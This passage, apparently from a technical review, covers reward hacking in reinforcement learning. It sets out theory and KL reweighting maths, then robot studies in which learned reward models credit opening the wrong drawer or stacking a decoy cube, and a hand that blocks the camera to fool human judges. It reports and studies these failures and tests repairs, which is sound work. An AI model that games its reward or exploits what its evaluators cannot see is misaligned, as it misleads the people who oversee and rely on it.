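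With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy can therefore safely omit parts of the task only if their combined value doesn't exceed the value of any single part it includes.

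Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training would never reach and because a hackable reward may never cause harm. Sorg's penalty for eating fish, for example, is hackable with respect to the designer's values, yet it trained the best agent for the lifetime it had. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a safe, controlled setting and testing it before deployment.

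### How optimisation reweights rollouts

The theorem doesn't say which policies training will favour. For one common kind of training, a short calculation does. The policy maximises its average learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

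Here $\tau$ is a rollout and $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy produces it. The divergence is zero when the two policies produce every rollout equally often, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on rollouts that used to be rare. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so the objective is

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

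where $r(\tau)$ is the score of the whole rollout. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a constant $\mu$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$r(\tau) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} - \beta - \mu = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(\tau)$ gives

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Optimisation therefore multiplies each rollout's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The formula has no term for whether the rollout deserved its score.

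Suppose (all numbers invented) that the initial policy opens the middle drawer in 20 per cent of rollouts, opens the wrong drawer in 10 per cent and fails in some other way in 70 per cent. The reward model gives these outcomes 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.2:

| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Multiplier $e^{r/0.2}$ | 20.1 | 20.1 | 2.7 |
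| Share × multiplier | 4.02 | 2.01 | 1.90 |
| After training | 51% | 25% | 24% |

The success rate and the rate of opening the wrong drawer both more than double. Someone who watched only the success rate would think training had gone well.

Weak optimisation, which means a large $\beta$, has the same tendency. In that case $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the share $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ becomes approximately

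$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's mean reward and $\bar r$ is the average over all rollouts. An outcome grows if its mean reward exceeds the average. In the example the average is 0.32, so wrong-drawer openings grow even though they never outscore successes. Raising $\beta$ to 1 slows the change, but their share still rises, from 10 to 13 per cent. If a policy can exchange an outcome only for certain others, the relevant average is over the outcomes it competes with.

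The more strongly a policy is optimised, the more its behaviour depends on which outcome scores highest. Suppose the reward model gives the wrong drawer 0.65 instead of 0.6. At $\beta = 0.2$ the policy succeeds 47 per cent of the time, far more often than at the start. Under stronger optimisation, at $\beta = 0.02$, it succeeds only 14 per cent of the time and opens the wrong drawer in the other 86 per cent.

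*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same problem by splitting a flawed reward into a true part $q$ and a spurious part $s$:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Each rollout's multiplier is then $e^{\alpha q/\beta}$ times $e^{(1-\alpha)s/\beta}$. In the drawer task, $q$ might be whether the middle drawer is open and $s$ whether any drawer has moved. Lowering $\beta$ strengthens both factors, so the spurious feature $s$ gains influence along with the real one, $q$.

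The formula assumes that a policy can produce any mix of the initial policy's rollouts, but a neural network can only approximate the ideal mix. Training may also create behaviour that the initial policy never showed, and the formula can't predict this behaviour.

### More capable agents, worse results

The strength of optimisation also depends on the agent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) paired nine flawed rewards with true ones in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They mainly varied the size of the policy network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

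In one traffic simulation, the true reward was for short commutes, but the policies were trained on a proxy that rewarded high average speed. Policies with small networks merged a controlled car onto the highway. Those with larger networks stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers in the stopped car no closer to their destination.

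As networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly. Extrapolating from smaller networks would have given a designer little warning. The proxy and true reward were usually positively correlated, even when hacking occurred. The correlation was lower for trained policies than for policies early in training, which would fit with optimisation moving a policy to places where the proxy is less accurate.

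Greater capability didn't always hurt. In the Atari game, larger networks trained to survive without shooting flew more skilfully and also scored more points. With another proxy in that game, larger networks did no harm, but longer training did. The insulin result is a debatable example of hacking because the proxy measured the patient's health risk and the "true" reward measured cost, so the supposedly misaligned policy gave safer treatment at a higher price.

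Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tests, where random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

These experiments are several years old, and none involved manipulation. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reused the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations, though for insulin they describe health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. In all three, unrestricted training on the proxy again gave much worse results than the starting policy. This confirms that hacking occurs, but their main experiments compare remedies rather than network sizes, so they don't retest how hacking changes with capability.

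### Staying close to the starting policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking less strictly than Skalse and colleagues do. They call a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a starting policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves that the rewards its method repairs aren't hackable in this sense, but a policy can earn as much true reward as the starting policy and still be mediocre.

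With $J$ for the true return and $\tilde J$ for the proxy return, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left[\frac{\tilde J(\pi) - \tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right]$$

where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the starting policy. The term $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the two policies behave. It is the average, over the new policy's steps, of how many times more common each step has become, minus 1. A gain on the proxy guarantees a true gain only if it is larger than the square root, which shrinks as the proxy becomes more accurate and the policy stays closer to its start.

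The bound applies to the drawer example if each rollout counts as a single choice among three outcomes. The correlation between score and success is 0.76, $\chi^2$ is about 1.0, and the learned score rises by 1.0 standard deviations. The theorem then guarantees that success rises by at least 19 percentage points, and the actual rise is 31. The theorem doesn't cover the rise in wrong-drawer openings, because the true reward here counts only successes. Staying close to the starting policy also does little to prevent these openings, since that policy already opened the wrong drawer in one rollout out of ten.

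The remedy is better suited to behaviour that was originally rare. A step that has become 100 times as common adds 99 to the $\chi^2$ average but only 4.6 to the KL average, so the $\chi^2$ penalty discourages such changes more strongly than a KL penalty does.

Penalising changes in the states a policy visits can also matter more than penalising changes in its actions. In the insulin simulation, slightly smaller doses at each step eventually pushed glucose far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a robot whose gripper drifts by 1 millimetre per step will be 20 centimetres off after 200 steps and may be at another drawer. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty on actions alone fails to guarantee a true improvement.

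They estimate the $\chi^2$ penalty with a network trained to distinguish the two policies' steps. The table gives median true returns, with traffic and insulin in thousands, and higher is better:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
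| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. The $\chi^2$ penalty also recovered most of the possible improvement for traffic and insulin, but only about a tenth of it for the pandemic. These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method its best true return, and a designer couldn't identify that strength without access to the true reward. The theory gives a recommended strength, but calculating it also requires knowing the correlation with the true reward.

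### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

EPIC also needs the true reward, or a good substitute for it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's ranking of rollouts instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares that ranking with the order of the rollouts' returns:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

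$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y$ counts pairs that tie only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect it if the rollouts share a distribution of starting states. The coefficient resembles CARD's test of whether successes outrank failures, but it gives a degree of agreement rather than a pass or fail.

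In one example, a reward function assigns 10 to a safe drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A policy that drives safely 90 per cent of the time and otherwise crashes averages 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, which gives a Kendall rank correlation of 0.67.

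Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a 16-square version of the food-and-water world. Participants picked the reward that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward values, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The ranking came from the task's own fitness measure rather than a human expert, so the study didn't test how well the coefficient works with inconsistent human judgements. A 2026 follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, extends the idea from tuning rewards to learning them.

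A person can't rank thousands of rollouts, but in this small world, 12 varied rollouts gave nearly the same results as 1,200. The selection still has to include the failures that matter. Suppose a person ranks opening the middle drawer first, doing nothing second and opening the wrong drawer last, and the reward model scores them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6. The coefficient is 0 across all three rollouts, but it rises to a perfect 1 if the wrong-drawer rollout is left out.

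## Robot experiments where policies exploited a learned reward, and the repairs tested

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Its only reward came from a vision-language model that classified the attempt so far as complete (1) or incomplete (0). Across five training runs, the predicted reward kept rising while true success stayed at zero.

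The model often output 1 while the arm was still picking up the nut. It gave a reward at every step, so the arm could collect these false positives repeatedly, much like the arm that hovers beside the drawer handle. On recorded demonstrations, the model wrongly passed only 5.3 per cent of clips that stopped before the nut was in place, but it passed just 0.6 per cent of clips that showed the finished task. Clips of unfinished attempts were therefore about nine times as likely to be rewarded as clips of finished ones.

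Human judges can make similar mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched video of a robot hand and judged whether it was holding an object. They saw the scene from only one angle, and the policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand seemed to be grasping it. In response, the researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

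### Rewriting the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues' repair, Demo2Reward, leaves the vision-language model unchanged and rewrites the instruction it receives. It needs a few successful demonstrations, three per task in simulation, with a label for each frame showing whether the task is complete. Cutting a demonstration off at every step turns it into many clips, some finished and some not. A second vision-language model sees the current instruction, its error rates and a few misjudged clips, and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the proposal if it raises

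$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}$$

The small weight makes false positives matter far more than missed successes. It also creates a trap, because an instruction that makes the model always answer 0 scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. A search that lands there rarely recovers, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten searches of 100 steps for each task and kept the best result. On the demonstrations, the model's answers changed as follows:

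| Task | Unfinished clips wrongly accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The zeros in the middle column come from the same clips the search used, so the model may still make false positives on new rollouts. The last task also lost most of its correct rewards.

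Policies trained with the new instructions still did better in these experiments, where the model judged each attempt once, at the end. Success rates rose by up to 40 per cent on four Meta-World tasks. On one of them, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, they came close to those of policies trained on the true success signal. On a physical arm putting a lid on a pot, the new instruction gave a success rate about 20 per cent higher than the original after 100 episodes, averaged over three training runs, and roughly matched the true signal.

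Some of the new instructions include details from the demonstrations that the task doesn't require. One instruction for closing a box, for example, counts the task as complete only if the robot has lifted the box off the table. Policies trained with it did about as well as those trained with the other instructions, but Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method could overfit if the scene looks different during policy training. The only failures among the clips are successful attempts cut short, so the search has no examples of other failures, such as handling the wrong object.

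### Full marks for the wrong object

That failure hurt results in one of the physical experiments with general-purpose reward models. Liang and colleagues say RoboReward did worse on their one-stage task because it often gave the top score for unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. A top score also ended the episode, so the arm received full reward for the mistake and had no time to correct it. On the two-stage task, unreliable scores also disrupted the switch from the first stage to the second.

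Robometer's training data included a countermeasure. Liang and colleagues paired videos with instructions for other tasks and set the correct progress score to zero, so that the model would learn to give no credit for doing the wrong task well. In their tests, it matched videos to instructions better than competing models did. But two tasks drawn at random from a million rollouts usually differ in more than the object involved, so a model can learn to tell "open the drawer" from "fold the towel" without learning to tell the middle drawer from the upper one.

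### Training on Robometer with another drawer in reach

Luo and colleagues tested this case directly. In their drawer task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer started partly open. They counted a *wrong-object failure* if the arm failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a wrong-object failure meant stacking a decoy cube instead. The decoy was either blue or nearly the same red as the target.

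The policies were *diffusion policies*, which produce a short sequence of movements by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Luo and colleagues first trained the drawer policy by imitation, with no learned reward. They then trained it with 40 rounds of reinforcement learning of 126 episodes each, or 5,040 episodes per run. For the reward, Robometer used eight frames of the rollout to estimate the probability that the task was complete at the end.

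As a control, they trained the same starting policy in the same way on true completion, measured by the simulator as the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 millimetres, up to a maximum of 1. They then tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions and used the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models never saw, to label the outcomes. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of rollouts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1 per cent. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

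| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, used as its developers recommend | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With Robometer as the reward, training increased wrong-drawer openings about as much as right-drawer openings, and both rose in all five runs. Wrong-object failures increased by 9.2 points more than with true completion as the reward (95 per cent interval 5.4 to 13.0), and three further runs for each reward gave a similar result. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the difference.

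The third row matters because Liang and colleagues don't use the final success probability alone as a reward. Their method penalizes each step, gives partial credit for progress, and ends the episode once the success probability passes 0.6. But on a large set of drawer rollouts, 89 per cent of wrong-object failures reached that threshold, compared with only 73 per cent of successes. The wrong-object failures also reached it sooner, so they received fewer step penalties.

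The effect was smaller with a second starting policy, tested on another drawer layout. Training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while training on true completion raised success by 13.3 and left wrong-object failures about the same. The second policy had already trained on both reward models, so the first policy is the cleaner test. The second policy's new wrong-object failures came mostly from rollouts that had previously failed in some other way. Across five runs, 189 of those rollouts became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes. Another 45 rollouts went from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 went from wrong-object failure to success.

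Stronger optimisation can make success fall too. Luo and colleagues also froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector that chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for it. With one of the two learning algorithms tested, the selector concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences in two drawer runs on Robometer. Over 128 test rollouts, successes fell from 22 to 8 and wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107. Monitoring the success rate would catch this failure but not the problem in the main experiment, where success rose.

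### Trials on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm, without further training, in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each condition had 120 trials. For the trained policies, these came from three training runs with 40 trials each. They ran the first three conditions in mixed order, having fixed the main comparison in advance, and tested the last one, their repair, afterwards:

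| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The difference in wrong-object failures between Robometer and true completion is 14.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains in success are less certain, since a rise from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent over 120 trials could be due to chance.

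### How a good accuracy score hides the problem

Before any reinforcement learning, Robometer seemed accurate on the starting policy's rollouts, with an AUROC of 0.850. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539.

The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Of the 424 failed rollouts, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, such as never moving a drawer. Robometer separated successes from the second group well, with an AUROC of 0.914, so

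$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

The overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success. On the second drawer layout, Robometer ranked most wrong-object failures above successes. Its AUROC for separating successes from these failures was 0.372 across the starting and trained policies, while its overall AUROC was 0.813.

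Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions to find out how much the instruction mattered. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02, so Robometer does distinguish between kinds of task. With "open the top drawer", the average score for rollouts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75 when it should have fallen. This was higher than the 0.60 average for rollouts that had opened the top drawer. RoboReward had the same problem. Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction from the score for the right one didn't help, because the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

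### A check before training

The reweighting formula says that, under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds that of the rollouts it competes with. Luo and colleagues turn this into a check that needs only the starting policy:

1. Run the starting policy on the test conditions, without training it.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
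3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the rollouts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make wrong-object failures more common.

The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts in the experiments, about a tenth or less of a single training run. A person can label that many videos from a physical robot. In the hardware trials, the check would have revealed that Robometer scored the starting policy's wrong-object failures higher than its successes, with averages of 0.59 and 0.34. The average across all 120 trials was 0.10.

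The difficult part is deciding which rollouts a failure replaces, since those are the ones to compare it with. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout, so it should be compared with the average of all of them. In stacking, the starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. A decoy stack therefore mainly replaced a target stack, so it should be compared with successes.

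The nine studies, each comparing one reward with true completion or success from the same starting policy, gave these results. All use Robometer unless the first column names another reward, and two of the averages for wrong-object stacks (0.52 and 0.45) come from Luo and colleagues' breakdown of scores by position:

| Study | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of competing rollouts | Predicted to grow? | Wrong-object rate before → after |
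|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first layout | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, developers' recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second layout | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target in first position, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in second position, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
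| Stacking, target in first position, both decoys | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target in first position, near-red decoy, re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training, all but those in the first and fourth rows. Where the rise was only from 14 to 16 per cent, the re-rendered reward did no worse than true completion.

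The stacking results are the most persuasive, because the same reward model, robot and task produced opposite outcomes. Robometer scored a stack more highly if the cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. With the near-red decoy in that position, training raised wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 per cent. With the cubes swapped, training eliminated those stacks and raised success to 88 per cent. With both decoys in training, the blue one's low scores outweighed the positional bias. The policy chose the same position with either decoy, so it learned to take the target.

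These predictions depend on choosing the right comparison. If Luo and colleagues had compared decoy stacks with all rollouts, as on the drawer task, the check would have wrongly predicted more wrong-object stacks in both placements where they disappeared. They avoided this by first studying how the starting policy chose a cube, a step that a team short on time might skip.

The nine studies are also not fully independent, since five share a task and four of those share a starting policy. The check predicts the direction of a change but not its size. For Robometer on the first drawer layout, reweighting the starting rollouts predicted an increase of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, but the measured increase was 10.9 points in the first five runs and 10.2 over all eight.

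On the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds of training, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Stopping early would have limited this increase, but it would also have prevented most of the gain in success.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues' repair removes the credit a policy gets for moving objects the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated rollout, a program restores the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames. It leaves the arm and the named object where they were, returns every other object to its starting position, re-renders the images and passes them to Robometer with the same instruction.

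If the arm pulled out the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position, with the gripper somewhere in front of it. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

Policies trained on the re-rendered reward improved about as much as those trained on true completion. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent, and none of the three runs ended with a wrong-object stack. On the physical arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward had less than half as many wrong-object failures as the Robometer policies and succeeded about as often.

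Two controls show that the reset itself matters. The first rendered the final scene a second time without moving anything, and the three stacking runs still ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 trials. The second was a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre. 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful drawer rollouts had moved another drawer that far, so the rule removed the reward for nearly every success, and training reduced the number of successes to 25.

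This repair needs a simulator because the scene has to be changed after the fact and captured again from the same angle, with the arm in the same pose. On a real cabinet, the arm would be in the way and the original moment couldn't be recreated. Training in simulation and then moving the policy to a robot avoids this problem if the simulator is close enough to the real task. The program must also know which objects the instruction names. Because it restores everything else, the reward model can't detect harm to other objects, so a policy that opens both drawers gets the same credit as one that opens only the middle drawer.

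### How far the drawer and stacking results reach

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned whole policies on only two simulated tasks, with between one and eight runs per reward, and tested only the drawer task on hardware. Their policies were also weak, and even after training on true completion, the arm opened the right drawer in less than a third of simulated attempts on the first layout. A policy that already succeeds most of the time has fewer low-scoring failures to turn into wrong-object failures, so its average score is higher and the check might give a different result. The partly open upper drawer may also have made the wrong-object mistake unusually easy.

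The check can measure a bad outcome only if someone has named it first. Luo and colleagues looked for wrong-object failures because Liang and colleagues had already reported them. A gripper blocking the camera would be counted under "other failure", where a few high scores would go unnoticed in a low average. If the starting policy never blocks the camera, the check has no examples of it to score, although training might produce that behaviour later.

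### Comparing the repairs

The repairs differ mainly in what information they add to the learned reward:

| Repair | What it needs | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten instruction | 3 to 10 labelled demonstrations per task | Higher success in simulation and on one physical task |
| Outcome verifier | 384 labelled rollouts for the drawer, 456 or 2,536 for stacking | On the second drawer layout, success up 15.8 points and wrong-object failures down 1.2 |
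| Re-rendered reward | A simulator and a list of the objects the instruction names | Success up, with little or no growth in wrong-object failures on two tasks |
| Hard negatives | Recordings or edited images of failures that resemble success | Better accuracy on recordings |
| True success signal plus learned progress | A reliable success check on every training rollout | 15 successes in 20 physical trials, against 10 without the learned progress |

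An *outcome verifier* is a small classifier trained to recognise success at one task. Luo and colleagues trained theirs on features from the policy's cameras, with labels from the simulator. Of the 384 drawer rollouts, 288 came from policies in earlier development runs, including some trained on learned rewards, so the verifier's training data included failures that optimisation produces. VICE uses its policy's failures in a similar way.

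The verifier alone raised success by 15.8 points, and multiplying its score by Robometer's did no better, at 15.5 points. A team training one robot on one task may therefore do better with its own classifier, trained on a few hundred labels, than with a general-purpose reward model. But each new task needs new labels, and a policy trained for longer might learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes too.

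*Hard negatives* are failures that look like successes. *PAKT* (2026), which trains robots for tasks such as inserting memory modules into a computer, uses about 3,000 negative and 1,500 positive images per task for its success classifier. The negatives deliberately include images of parts that are only partly inserted, sit unevenly or touch the wrong slot. This is practical for a single task because an operator can create these near misses by steering the arm.

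General-purpose reward models need examples, across many objects and scenes, in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Lee and colleagues had already trained RoboReward on successful videos with changed instructions, but it still rewarded the wrong drawer. Their method and Liang and colleagues' both produce videos that don't match the instruction, but evidently too few with the right action on the wrong object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding these, although they didn't train a reward model to test the idea. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) creates them by editing an image so that the gripper holds or approaches a different object, while the robot keeps its pose and the correct object stays elsewhere in the scene.

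Another option is to show a reward model examples of failure in its prompt. *Position* (2026), which argues that reward models for robots need data on bad behaviour, reports that this raised accuracy by about 10 per cent even on its hardest tasks, using tools and pouring liquid. On these tasks, the model needed a score for each moment, showing where the reward should fall, as well as descriptions and videos of failures.

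Even when the true sparse reward is kept, a policy can still exploit the learned one, depending on how the two are combined. DenseReward's formula gives −1 plus the progress score at each decision until the task succeeds. Suppose (with invented scores) that the model gives 0.9 to an arm that has opened the wrong drawer and 0.2 to one that has done nothing. The arm with the wrong drawer open then loses 0.1 per decision, while the idle arm loses 0.8. Success is still best because it ends the losses, but if the arm rarely succeeds, training strongly favors opening the wrong drawer.

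Multiplying the learned score by a true 0-or-1 success signal would remove that incentive, since every failure would earn zero, but it would also remove all the partial credit that made the learned reward useful. Adding the learned score as a potential would keep the guidance during an attempt and cancel the credit by the end. Luo and colleagues tested neither combination. Their closest experiment multiplied Robometer by the verifier's output, a probability that can still give a failed rollout some credit.

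## When the fitness function is itself an incomplete measure of the goal

Luo and colleagues measured true completion only by how far the middle drawer was open. A policy could score perfectly while bending the handle or shaking everything off the top of the cabinet.

### What a success count leaves out

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a search has found two rewards. The first trains an arm that pulls gently, opens the drawer in 90 of 100 rollouts and damages nothing. The second trains an arm that yanks the drawer open in 95 of 100 rollouts but tips the cabinet over in 20 of those. The fitness scores are 0.90 and 0.95, so the search returns the second reward. Testing each policy on more rollouts would only make this choice more certain.

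If the gentle arm also succeeded 95 times, the two rewards would tie and the choice between them would be random. Leaving a requirement out of the fitness function therefore does the most harm when meeting that requirement makes success harder, as being gentle does if the attempt ends after ten seconds.

Success measures in standard benchmarks can be incomplete too. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a Meta-World episode counts as a success if the simulator's success flag is on for at least one of 500 steps, so a drawer that opens and then slides shut could pass. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness functions Eureka optimises may not fully match what people want.

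### How people rated the policies

To see how far benchmark scores agree with human judgement, two authors of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rated 257 clips of trained policies. They rated *completion* (did the robot do the task?) and, for most clips, *naturalness* (did it do the task the way they expected?) on five-point scales. They did not know which search method had produced each clip. The table compares completion ratings with benchmark scores, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

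| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (single arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple control) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax (caring for a person) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

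The correlations were lowest on Assistax and HumanoidBench, for different reasons. On Assistax, the raters were probably too generous. They saw the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. On HumanoidBench, the score rewarded upright forward movement that the raters did not consider walking or crawling.

Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's standard for success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To test whether reinforcement learning alone explained the strange movements, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies, so the benchmark's reward is at least partly at fault. For walking, that reward combines posture, forward speed and low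 effort, none of which depends on which way the robot faces.

The most alarming example is an Assistax policy for scratching a patient's itch, which scored well on the benchmark's handwritten reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, enough to cause severe pain. The reward includes terms for contact force, but they didn't stop the policy from pressing this hard.

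Even in a study this small, the force measurement alone is enough to show that high scores and unacceptable behaviour can occur together, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Nine out of 67 is not an estimate of how often this happens, because the researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores and the humanoid clips come from only two tasks. The interval for Assistax extends down to zero. Most humanoid ratings were also near the bottom of the scale, which by itself tends to lower a correlation.

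Both raters knew the purpose of the study. On clips both had seen, their completion ratings had a correlation of 0.83, but their naturalness ratings had a correlation of only 0.54. Unnatural behaviour also isn't always bad. Li and colleagues' policy pushed a can into place, although every demonstration had shown a grasp. This might have scored low on naturalness without doing any harm.

### Judges who can't see the outcome

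When no program can compute $F$, a person or another model has to judge the rollouts. In the method developed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person watches two short clips and picks the one closer to the goal, and the robot learns its goal from many such choices. In the paper's experiments, people gave feedback on about 0.1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

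OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* gives an early account of a robot hand that only seemed to be grasping an object. A more accurate model of the human evaluator's preferences would not have prevented this, because the evaluator's judgement was the fitness function, and the evaluator judged the grasp successful. Adding depth cues dealt with this illusion, but a policy could still exploit anything else the evaluator couldn't see.

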